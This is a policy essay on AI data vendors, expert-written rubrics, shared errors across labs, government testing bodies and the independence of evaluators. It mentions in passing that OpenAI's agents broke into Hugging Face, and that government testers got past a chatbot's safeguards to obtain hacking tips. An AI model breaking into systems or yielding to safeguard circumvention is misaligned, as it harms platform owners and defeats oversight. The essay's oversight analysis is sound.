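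Investors are betting on Chinese alternatives. One Chinese vendor reached a valuation of $1 billion with only $30 million in orders, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. A ban on sales to Chinese labs would probably slow them for a while and then leave them with their own suppliers. It would also be hard to write, because lawyers and doctors in dozens of countries have the expertise and could sell it directly to a Chinese firm. A narrower rule for environments that teach hacking or biological design would affect fewer people and address the most dangerous material.

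### The same mistakes in several models

If a vendor's cardiologists write a rubric that rewards a treatment the profession abandoned last year, and five labs buy the rubric, all five models may recommend the old treatment. A patient who doubts one chatbot's answer and asks another could then get the same answer and feel reassured.

If five labs used independent groups of experts, and each group had a 5 percent chance of making this mistake, all five models would share it about once in three million cases, compared with 5 percent of cases if the labs all bought the same dataset. The true difference is smaller because real experts are not fully independent. Cardiologists, for example, read the same journals and textbooks. But a shared dataset still removes most of the benefit of having five labs.

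Such sharing is likely because vendors sell standard datasets to several customers, and their contractors often work for other vendors too. Foody writes that Mercor's frontier labs and business customers draw on the same expert network, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and that lessons from one side improve its work for the other. He presents this as an advantage, and mostly it is, but a misconception about what makes a good contract can spread from the labs to the businesses in the same way. A bank that uses a lab's supplier to help test the lab's model may therefore approve errors that the supplier taught the model.

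Outsiders can seldom trace an error that several models share to a data vendor, because labs keep their vendor contracts confidential. Models from different labs do make the same mistakes, as several did on physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*, but they are also trained on much of the same web text. Some developers also train on the answers of other companies' models, which would spread errors even between labs that share no vendor.

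A vendor could test for this fairly easily. Suppose it finds 50 wrong official answers in a dataset it sold to five labs. It puts those 50 questions to the buyers' models and to models from labs that never bought the dataset. If the other labs' models give the same wrong answer as the dataset five times and the buyers' models do so 20 times, the dataset probably caused the difference. The vendor knows which answers are wrong and who bought the dataset, but it has little reason to publish the result.

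One advantage of sharing a vendor is that if it discovers the outdated treatment, it can warn all five labs the same day, whereas five in-house teams would each have to find the mistake themselves. This works only if the vendor keeps a record of who bought which items and admits the error, and a contract could require both.

### Can labs simply switch?

Labs can stop using a vendor quickly. Meta paused its work with Mercor within days of the breach. Replacing a vendor takes longer, but the labs that left Scale already had other vendors to turn to. SemiAnalysis notes that business was moving to Surge and others even before Meta invested in Scale. The Information says that data start-ups seem to lack any lasting advantage over one another.

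The main cost of switching vendors is teaching new people the lab's rules. If a vendor has 500 experts on a project and each spent 40 paid hours learning the rules, the lab has to pay for another 20,000 hours of teaching, which costs $3 million at Mercor's average price. It may need fewer hours, since some of the same experts will probably turn up at the new vendor. A frontier lab can afford this, but a delay of several weeks before an important release could cost it much more.

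These examples all come from a market where new vendors kept appearing and several vendors supplied experts in most professions. If Mercor bought Surge, or if one vendor signed up nearly all the willing radiologists, labs would find it harder to switch vendors. Switching also protects only future work. Google could stop sending orders to Scale, but Scale still knew what Google had ordered before.

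### Several vendors, one platform

Labs can guard against these risks by using more than one vendor. According to The Information, Anthropic has tried many start-ups, and its teams or individual researchers often sign their own contracts, whereas OpenAI has one central team to manage its vendors. Separate contracts make it easier to try a new supplier, while a central team can more easily notice when several teams depend on the same one.

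A lab can reduce its reliance on one vendor by splitting a large order between two, at little extra cost. If it splits an order of 5,000 rubrics, it has to check about 149 from each vendor instead of 149 in total. At the prices used earlier, that adds about $124,000 to an order of $7.5 million, or less than 2 percent. Splitting an order of 200 rubrics adds proportionally more, because the lab would have to check 78 from each half, or 156 instead of 105. That adds about $43,000 to a $300,000 order, or about 14 percent. For small orders in rare professions, it is probably better to stay with one vendor and have another in mind as a backup.

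Dividing work among more vendors makes a breach more likely but smaller, so the average loss stays the same. Suppose each vendor has a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a year. A lab with one vendor has a 5 percent chance of losing everything it has stored there. If the lab divides its work equally among four vendors and breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 19 percent, but the lab will usually lose only a quarter of its work. This helps a lab that could survive small leaks but not a large one. But if the lab sends its full plan to all four vendors so that they understand the project, a breach at any of them exposes the whole plan, so the chance of losing it rises from 5 to 19 percent.

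The lab can also keep the tasks on its own platform, as Mercor's Open Box allows, so that the vendor holds only names, interviews and payment records. This protects the tasks if someone hacks or buys the vendor, and leaves the vendor with no finished dataset to resell. But experts can still photograph their screens or remember what they wrote, and the lab has to secure the platform. Labs can fail at that too, as Meta did with recordings of its own employees.

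Neither precaution does much to prevent shared mistakes, since two vendors may supply the same cardiologist, and a private platform doesn't change what she believes. It would be better for the lab to have one vendor's experts write the tasks and another's review them, after checking that nobody works for both. The reviewers then have no reason to protect the vendor that wrote the tasks. But both vendors see every task, so a lab has to choose between secrecy and a second vendor's review. It might use its own reviewers for a secret product. For ordinary medical questions, where a leak would do little harm, it should probably have the second vendor review the tasks.

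No lab can secure its vendors' computers by itself. Kannegieter proposes that the US government give important data companies threat intelligence, security testing and support after an attack, as the National Security Agency already does for military contractors. The government would then be paying to protect datasets that some of these companies also sell to Chinese labs, so it would probably want a say in who they sell to.

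## Can governments build this capacity?

Britain has built much of this capacity. The United States has a far smaller team that lost two directors in 2026, and the European Union relies heavily on outside groups. All three get outsiders to write test questions. Governments can afford the chemists and doctors who judge such questions, but they struggle to hire AI researchers. Their rules on secrecy and conflicts of interest also keep out many people who would take the job.

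### What a government needs

A government that only tests frontier models needs far less material than a lab that trains them. A few thousand good questions may be enough, while labs order hundreds of thousands of rubrics. The government needs experts to write the questions, people who can judge a model's answers, and someone who can tell whether the material it buys is good.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute, Britain's testing body, combined these abilities in its first year. Domain experts wrote rubrics, a model grader applied them, and the institute calibrated the grader against scores from human experts. These automated tests took a few days. If the results were worrying, specialists spent another week or two probing the model by hand. The most serious cases could lead to an uplift study, in which some people attempt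 a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help and others attempt it with only ordinary tools such as internet search.

This order saves money but makes the first step critical. If a rubric wrongly fails good answers, a dangerous model looks harmless and nobody starts the more careful tests. The institute listed such false negatives as an open problem. A bad rubric is a more serious problem for a government, which could miss a dangerous model, than for a lab that buys one and wastes some training.

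### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and is distributing over £15 million in research grants. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute but did not specify over how many years.

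The institute's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Paying 100 people the maximum would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the annual budget, so the pay limit probably restricts who the institute can hire more than the budget does.

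That limit matters much less for domain experts. Spread over 1,700 working hours a year, $195,000 is about $115 an hour, slightly more than the $111 that Mercor says it pays its experts on average. So a government that can't outbid OpenAI for researchers can still compete with vendors for chemists, at least those who want a steady job.

The institute works quickly. In April 2026 it published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it. No other government body outside the United States had access to the model for safety tests. In May the institute's testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips.

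Even so, the institute buys much of its material. The figures below come from DSIT's notices and two public contract listings, Intelapp's *AISI ChemBio* and Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*.

| Work bought | Value | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Research and tests on hacking and autonomous AI | £5 million | Stotles |
| Running a fund for research on harmful requests and ways round safeguards | £2.3 million | DSIT |
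| Chemistry and biology questions, rubrics, expert baselines and grading | £950,000 | Intelapp |
| Designing and running uplift studies | £692,955 | DSIT |
| A review of the institute's own risk-assessment methods | £63,543 | DSIT |

These five contracts total about £9 million over more than one year. The list is incomplete. For example, DSIT (2025) sought a supplier of participants for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people. But unless the institute has much larger contracts elsewhere, it spends most of its money on its own staff, computing and grants.

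The chemistry and biology contract closely resembles what labs buy from vendors. The supplier writes questions and rubrics, has human experts attempt the questions for comparison, and grades answers. The institute gives detailed guidance for each delivery. An AI Security Institute tender with the same estimated value also asks for help calibrating automated graders. PublicTechnology reports that under another contract, the security company Pattern Labs met one of the institute's researchers every week to show progress and get feedback. These meetings gave the institute much the same early control that OpenAI gets from its own platform.

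Britain sometimes pays outside bodies to recruit experts too. It gave one £720,000 to recruit them for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI risks, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025).

The institute can check its own test questions but not the labs' training data. It says its work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop models, but The Star reports that its researchers don't learn how the leading models are trained. The institute also has no regulatory power to demand this information. Neither account suggests that anyone at the institute reads the rubrics that labs buy from Mercor or Surge.

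### The American centre and its partners

The US counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

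At Mercor's average price, a set of 100 tasks like those of Handshake's bankers would cost about $855,000 in experts' time. The centre's entire budget would pay for fewer than 12 such sets, with nothing left for staff or computing.

Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government dismissed a new director within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and its officials were informally reporting to a White House office. Critics told ABC News that politics could alter or suppress its findings. Others thought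 being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

The centre has saved money by working with partners. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions and the first test from an agreement it signed with the centre in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale brought experience in building tests. The questions concern knowledge with both good and bad uses, such as a process that could make either a useful material or a harmful one. Experts selected the questions, evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, and Scale kept the set secret.

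US law generally doesn't let an agency pay its partner under this kind of research agreement, so Scale presumably paid most of its own costs. It has a commercial reason to do so. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar tests in any field the government cares about.

Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 percent. That score means the best models still get a third of dual-use chemistry wrong only if DualChem's official answers are right. If about 30 percent of those answers were wrong, as FutureHouse found for chemistry and biology in Humanity's Last Exam, a chemist who answered every question correctly would score about 70 percent, and the best models would already be close to that.

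Nothing published suggests that DualChem is this faulty. But outsiders can't recheck a secret test, so the government's own chemists have to. They would need to check 132 of the 600 questions and find no errors, by the same sampling rule as for deliveries to labs. One chemist could do this in less than four weeks, at an hour per question. FedScoop doesn't mention whether anyone at the centre has done so.

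NIST also tests models itself, through a programme its testing division launched in July. Developers can volunteer their models for tests on data they have never seen (NIST, 2026). The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, 2026). NIST is well suited to this work after decades of experience in measurement, although image analysis is much easier to score than advice on making a nerve agent.

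### What the European Union buys

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and restrict their availability. The Commission's AI Office needs technical help to do this, and in 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth a total of €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover risks such as hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, and the sixth covers software for testing AI agents.

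Contractors must write new tests that only the Commission may use, and must fit existing public tests into the same system. They must also run red-teaming exercises and uplift studies on request, and regularly brief the office on new models and incidents.

A group led by FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year project with two partners and three subcontractors. The Commission had budgeted about €1.8 million. Divided equally, that would give each of the six organisations about €100,000 a year, enough for roughly one specialist. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped prepare the Act's code of practice, won the lot on risks to society.

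The Commission is buying risk scenarios and danger thresholds as well as test questions. The contractors produce the scenarios and thresholds after workshops with the Commission, so they help define what counts as dangerous before they measure it. The AI Office takes part in the workshops and can also consult the Act's scientific panel, whose 60 members include specialists in testing models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed* (2026). Advisers can spot a badly chosen threshold, but the office's own staff must find time to read the questions.

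### Why governments hire slowly

Salary is only one obstacle. Peter Wallich, who used to advise the British institute on AI risk, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion rules frustrate specialists. Long security checks can exclude experts without many years of residence in Britain from classified work. He also thinks that hiding applicants' names and using standard interview panels, though meant to make hiring fair, can make unusual technical talent harder to recognise. A panel of generalists that doesn't know an applicant wrote a well-known paper may prefer someone who interviews well.

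Britain gave the institute specialist recruitment rules. The institute has also tried out "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring but keep interviews and oversight. A finance ministry can copy these exceptions more easily than it can raise salaries to Silicon Valley levels.

American agencies have several faster ways to bring in experts, but each has limits. Under one, an agency can borrow people from universities and nonprofits, but not from for-profit companies, and share the cost of their pay. Under another, it can appoint outside experts for short periods, but they may not do the work of regular employees. Even these usually take three to six months. A clearance for secret material then takes several more months, and one for the most sensitive material can take over a year. Only US citizens can get a clearance, which excludes many AI researchers working in America.

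Conflict-of-interest rules are expensive for people who own shares in AI companies. The investor Ian Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the British institute, which he now chairs. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 it seemed likely to reach $900 billion. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $100,000 at the first valuation would be worth $22.5 million at the second. Few people would give up that much to spend six months in government, but an examiner who kept the shares would profit from a good result for the company.

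A cardiologist or chemist who has never worked for an AI lab usually owns no shares in one. Many test questions involve no secrets, so the people who write and review them don't need security clearances. The rules on shares and clearances are mainly a problem for hiring people from labs and for work on the most dangerous subjects.

### Experts on call

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Law and AI, proposes that the US government keep outside experts ready for emergencies. In a crisis, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack on the power grid, a national reserve of people from companies, universities and nonprofits who already have security clearances would join the government within days. Reservists would practise together beforehand and have job protection similar to that of military reservists. The proposal also includes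 standby contracts with companies, faster clearances, new hiring powers, and a list of the experts agencies already employ.

The reserve was proposed for crises, but it would also suit the routine work of checking tests. If 50 scientists each gave two weeks a year, they would supply 4,000 hours, enough to check samples from 30 sets the size of DualChem. At $115 an hour, this would cost $460,000. The government could also call on a specialist in a rare field for a week without employing one all year.

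The weakness of a reserve is that many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that make them. A reservist from OpenAI shouldn't judge an OpenAI model, and OpenAI may refuse to release her during an emergency that involves its own systems. These problems matter much less for a university chemist, so a government could start with a reserve of domain experts and leave the harder problem of borrowing lab staff for later.

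### When only the state has the knowledge

For nuclear weapons, AI labs depend on the government for expertise, when it is usually the other way around. US law treats most information about designing these weapons as secret, whoever produces it, so an AI lab can't ask a vendor to recruit bomb designers and write a rubric. The experts work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the American arsenal, and for its laboratories.

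The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had developed a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as those about power stations or cancer treatment. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on a few hundred invented prompts. It reported that the classifier caught about 95 percent of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms.

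A test of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If one conversation in 100,000 were about building a weapon, a 1 percent rate would mean about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. People would have to read the flagged conversations, and they would need the NNSA's help again for the difficult ones.

The agency judged what was dangerous, and the lab did the engineering. The agency didn't have to publish its secrets or learn to train a model. Governments could do the same in other fields where they know things that companies don't, such as particular pathogens or their own methods of cyberattack.

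### Paying for labels directly

Some governments also pay for ordinary data labelling. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, announced in 2024 that it would spend about $700 million on labelled images to train models that recognise objects such as vehicles and ships. It later awarded the contract, worth up to $708 million, to Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia.

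The agency already employs many people who can tell a missile launcher from a lorry, but far too few to label everything. At $50 an hour, $708 million would pay for about 14 million hours, or 7,000 years of full-time work. Its analysts' time is better spent writing the labelling rules and checking samples of the labels. Outsiders can do little to judge the results, because much of the imagery and many of the models are secret.

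China treats data labelling as an industry to develop. In 2024 its National Data Administration chose seven cities, including Chengdu, Hefei and Shenyang, as national labelling bases. The bases were meant to attract companies, train workers and produce data for Chinese models. According to official figures, by mid-2025 they had built 524 datasets for 163 large models and generated over 8 billion yuan of business.

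Those numbers measure the bases' output, not its accuracy. If Chinese labs really pay American data companies about $500 million a year, the bases evidently don't yet meet the labs' demand for expert work. A state can find land, subsidies and thousands of trainees for a labelling centre fairly quickly, but it can't produce experienced lawyers or cardiologists that way.

### Who should write which tests?

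*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four options. A public body can write a test itself, write it with contractors, pay outsiders to write it independently, or leave it to the AI company. The memo came from a workshop involving Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative.

The first question would be who can do the work, which depends on how rare the skills are, whether the information is secret, how much access to the model the test developer needs, and what the test costs. The next would be which of the capable candidates is fastest and which are independent enough, given how serious the risk is. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, it also matters whether a public body would notice that the test doesn't work, and how long this would take.

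They recommend, for example, that public bodies write the test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because it may need classified information and deep access to the model. For a test of how much a model helps people with unclassified information, and for many hacking tests, they recommend funding several outside groups and perhaps also requiring AI companies to produce tests that others can verify. They also warn against exaggerating the need for secrecy, because much work on biological risk can use harmless questions about laboratory methods.

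Their criteria support both the NNSA's role and the British institute's contracts, but they don't cover how to weigh speed against independence. The question about noticing a bad test also depends on the public body having someone who could notice one. An agency without a virologist would have to answer no for every virology test, however carefully the supplier documented it.

Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues for a larger role for outsiders, whom it calls "the backbone" of government testing. They would build the tests, run them and report the findings. The government would choose which risks to test for beforehand and interpret the results, and AI companies would provide early access to their models. Scale says this needs no new law or agency and would let the US government assess a new Chinese model within days.

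Scale is right that a government can't wait until a dangerous model appears to recruit chemists, and that companies currently have too much control over what others test and publish. But Scale sells these tests, and its part-owner Meta makes some of the models that the government would want to examine. The proposal also has the government choose the subject and read the results without requiring anyone on its side to check the questions. If a third of the official answers were wrong, the score would be misleading however carefully the agency interpreted it.

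### Can a state buy the work and keep the judgement?

A government could close this gap by buying most of the writing and employing enough experts to judge it. The British institute already works roughly this way, with detailed guidance and weekly meetings. The experts would cost a modest amount. In a call for suppliers, DSIT listed eight fields in which it wanted outside research and testing, including hacking, criminal misuse and persuasion. Hiring two specialists in each field, so that one can disagree with the other, would take 16 people. At the British maximum of $195,000 each, they would cost about $3.1 million a year, less than a third of the American centre's budget.

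But two people can't cover a whole field. One of the eight fields combines chemistry with biology, and a chemist who knows explosives may miss an error about nerve agents. Reservists could fill some of these gaps, and the permanent staff would mainly need to know when a question is beyond them.

Checking samples also can't reveal what a test leaves out, such as the step in making a weapon that usually defeats amateurs. A government can notice such a gap only if it has people who worked out how an attack would happen before the supplier started writing the test. Outsourcing this work completely is risky, and the EU's contractors are doing a good deal of it.

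A shortage of suppliers can also weaken a government's position as a buyer. When the British institute wanted a review of its own methods, it didn't hold a competition "for technical reasons" and got one bid, from the French nonprofit SaferAI. SaferAI is also a partner in the FAR.AI group that works for the EU. So is SecureBio, which had already won a contract for biological tests from the American centre, according to SecureBio (2026). If a government doubts a supplier's work, the only other experts may be the supplier's partners. The government then has a greater need for its own staff, or has to borrow another government's.

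Speed is also a problem. The British institute spent six days on Mythos, and no government can hold a tender in that time. To work that fast, a government needs finished tests, people who already understand them, and contracts that let suppliers start at once.

No government has published how many errors its staff find in the tests it buys, so even the British case is promising but unproven. The institute could measure this fairly cheaply by planting 20 wrong answers in a delivery and counting how many its staff catch. The American centre could afford the same experiment, but only if its chemists stayed long enough to finish it.

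## Can tests and audits be independent when everyone uses the same suppliers?

A test can be only partly independent of a developer. By late 2026 some of the outside groups working inside Anthropic and OpenAI had gained much control over what they publish, but the labs still choose the groups and decide what they may see. Few of these groups are responsible for checking whether a test's questions and official answers are correct, which is where shared suppliers matter most.

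### Five ways to depend on a developer

Suppose an outside organisation tests whether a lab's model gives safe advice on heart disease. The test's independence depends on who pays for it, who writes the questions, who checks the official answers, who controls access to the model, and who may publish the result. Any one of these can compromise the test's independence even if the others don't. For example, a charity might pay for the whole test, but the lab might supply a more cautious version of the model than its customers use.

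Shared suppliers mainly affect a test's questions and answers. Suppose cardiologists write a 200-question test and give an outdated treatment as the official answer to ten of the questions. The same cardiologists wrote training data for model A, which therefore recommends the old treatment. Model B learned from other experts and recommends the current one. If both models answer 160 of the other 190 questions correctly, A scores 85 percent and B scores 80 percent, although B gives better advice.

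Nobody in this example has cheated, and the problem would be the same whoever paid for the test or published the scores. A second group of cardiologists could find the ten bad answers, but only if they don't share the mistake and the test maker lets them see the questions. Test makers have a good reason to refuse, because a developer could train its model on any questions that leak.

### Vendors that both train and examine

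Scale AI sells training data. It also co-published Humanity's Last Exam and runs public leaderboards that rank models, including those of Meta, which owns part of Scale. Mercor publishes APEX, the AI Productivity Index, which tests models on the work of investment bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors. It also sells training data made by people from those professions to labs.

The vendor pays for such a test, finds the experts, checks their answers and publishes the scores, so no lab controls the result directly. But Mercor earns most of its revenue from the labs, which gives it conflicting interests. A test that every model fails helps it sell data, but once a lab has bought $20 million worth of legal tasks, Mercor would like that lab's score to rise. It could influence the scores without faking anything by filling the next version of the test with the kinds of task it is best at teaching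 models to do.

It would still be a loss if vendors stopped publishing tests, because they have the experts and few other organisations would pay for so much of their time. A vendor could make its tests more credible by using different people for tests and for training data, and by disclosing which of the developers it ranks are customers. Outsiders like FutureHouse can audit a test on their own only when the questions are public, so a vendor could also let an outsider check a random sample of a secret test's answers.

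### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a test of original, extremely hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, which Epoch didn't say at the time. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see every problem and all the solutions except those to a held-out set of 50. Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems and answers to anyone else.

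Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it received before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know that an AI company was paying, although the contract would have allowed Epoch to tell them. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them and promised that in future it would disclose sponsorship and access from the start.

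OpenAI could have trained o3 on FrontierMath's problems and solutions. Epoch wrote in a reply under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to, but outsiders had no way to check whether it kept the agreement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

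If a model has memorised solutions, it should do worse on the 50 held-out problems, whose solutions OpenAI has never seen, than on the other 250. With so few held-out problems, though, a model that scores around 50 percent would need a gap of about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The held-out problems might also be harder. Epoch can check this by giving both sets to models from other developers, who have seen neither. If OpenAI's model drops 20 points on the held-out problems and the others drop two, memorisation is the likely cause.

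The set protects less than it seems to, because OpenAI still receives the 50 problems, though not their solutions. It could pay mathematicians to solve them, or order training tasks in the same branches of mathematics from a vendor. There is no sign that it did either, but a set that no developer can see would remove the doubt.

Errors in FrontierMath's problems may have distorted the scores more than the funding that caused the public argument. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed another 12. Those 147 problems made up 42 percent of the original 350, which included 50 from a harder expansion set. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. A held-out set doesn't help with such errors, because a wrong official answer counts against a model that answers correctly, whether or not the developer has seen it.

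OpenAI's ownership also makes the errors harder for outsiders to find. A government institute that wanted its own mathematicians to recheck the 300 problems would need OpenAI's agreement. Epoch has published only 12 problems from the current version. A random sample of 12 would almost certainly include a faulty problem if the error rate were 42 percent, but if it were 5 percent, the sample would include none more than half the time. Epoch did find the errors and publish the count, which few vendors do.

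### Can the same experts work for labs and evaluators?

An evaluator that needs cardiologists has to look for them in the same places vendors do. Many of Mercor's contractors also sign up with its competitors, so vendors evidently don't demand exclusivity from everyone, though they may still demand it from the rarest specialists.

Confidentiality agreements can also hide conflicts of interest. A cardiologist who applies to work for an evaluator may be barred from saying that she wrote rubrics on heart failure for OpenAI, or may not know which lab they were for. The evaluator could then hire her to write a test for the model she helped to train. Vendors could prevent this without revealing much by taking a list of names from the evaluator and marking those who had worked on medical data for that lab.

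Labs worry about the evaluators' staff too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks in October 2026 about stopping these staff from working inside two labs at once and about having lab employees watch them work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the next month, includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods, which usually limit where people may work after an assignment.

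Such rules reduce leaks but require more staff, and qualified people are scarce. If each of six companies needed its own team of six, evaluators would have to find 36 people whom the labs also want to hire. Someone who has seen only one lab also can't tell whether its tests are unusually weak.

### What changed when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Environmental regulators have long had a similar problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other half and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff from independent agencies repeated a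 random share of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors could earn more by being accurate.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), while the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The new rules made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the researchers' choice of auditors does not fully explain the difference.

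The plants' emissions then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much plants differ). If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to a point where only about 42 percent of plants were cleaner. The most polluting plants made the largest cuts.

### How far this carries over to AI

Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine, even when they take no money from them. A lab can decline to invite a group back, and the group then loses the access that makes its work valuable. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in exchange for access. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, stood by their findings. But they said the risk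 of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

That is far milder than what happened in Gujarat, where auditors made up numbers. Evaluators such as METR also have reputations among researchers, who would notice and publicise a false report. But the pressure comes from the same source in both cases.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them made auditors honest. Some AI evaluators have made only one of those changes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for instance, states that the nonprofit takes no payment from OpenAI for its work, but OpenAI still chose it. If auditors in Gujarat became honest mainly because of random assignment or repeat checks, refusing payment will achieve little.

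Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of auditors. If only four groups can examine how a frontier model behaves in training, and two have recently worked with the lab being audited, only two are left to choose from. Paying auditors from a central fund would be easier to arrange. If the six companies that signed a White House agreement on AI safety in September 2026 each contributed $5 million a year, the fund would receive $30 million a year, three times the budget of the American government's testing centre.

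Repeat checks would probably be the most useful part to copy, because they don't require redoing a whole audit. If an evaluator gets five findings wrong and a second team repeats a random fifth of all findings, the second team has about a 67 percent chance of repeating at least one of the wrong ones. In Gujarat, repeating a measurement meant taking another sample from the same chimney. But to repeat a test of an AI model, the second team needs the same version of the model, the same instructions and tools, and often the same internal records.

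The plants also faced legal limits on emissions and a regulator that could punish them, which gave them a reason to cut pollution once the reports were accurate. Most of what evaluators measure in AI models has no legal limit, so accurate reports may have less effect.

None of the Gujarat reforms addresses errors that everyone shares. If the auditors and the people who checked them had all used instruments from one manufacturer that read 20 percent too low, the repeat measurements would have confirmed the wrong figures. AI tests have the same problem when their questions come from the same few experts. An evaluator chosen by lottery and paid from a central fund would still get the wrong score from such tests.

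### METR's six staff inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release, and the developer decided whether and when they did so. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to give a meaningful result. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and would gain from more access, but an outsider who sees only the finished model can't examine what happened in training.

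In October 2026 Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing the redacted material.

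An earlier review shows why this access is useful. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had become too good for most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had given the same answer, up to 17 percent of their colleagues might have disagreed. METR could compare the conclusion with its own measurements of Claude models, but it hadn't run the survey. People inside the company could interview the respondents or survey many more employees.

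METR therefore has enough access to check much of the data behind Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic hasn't specifically asked it to check official answers, but METR might well do so anyway, since Anthropic says outside reviewers control their methods.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the second level may publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

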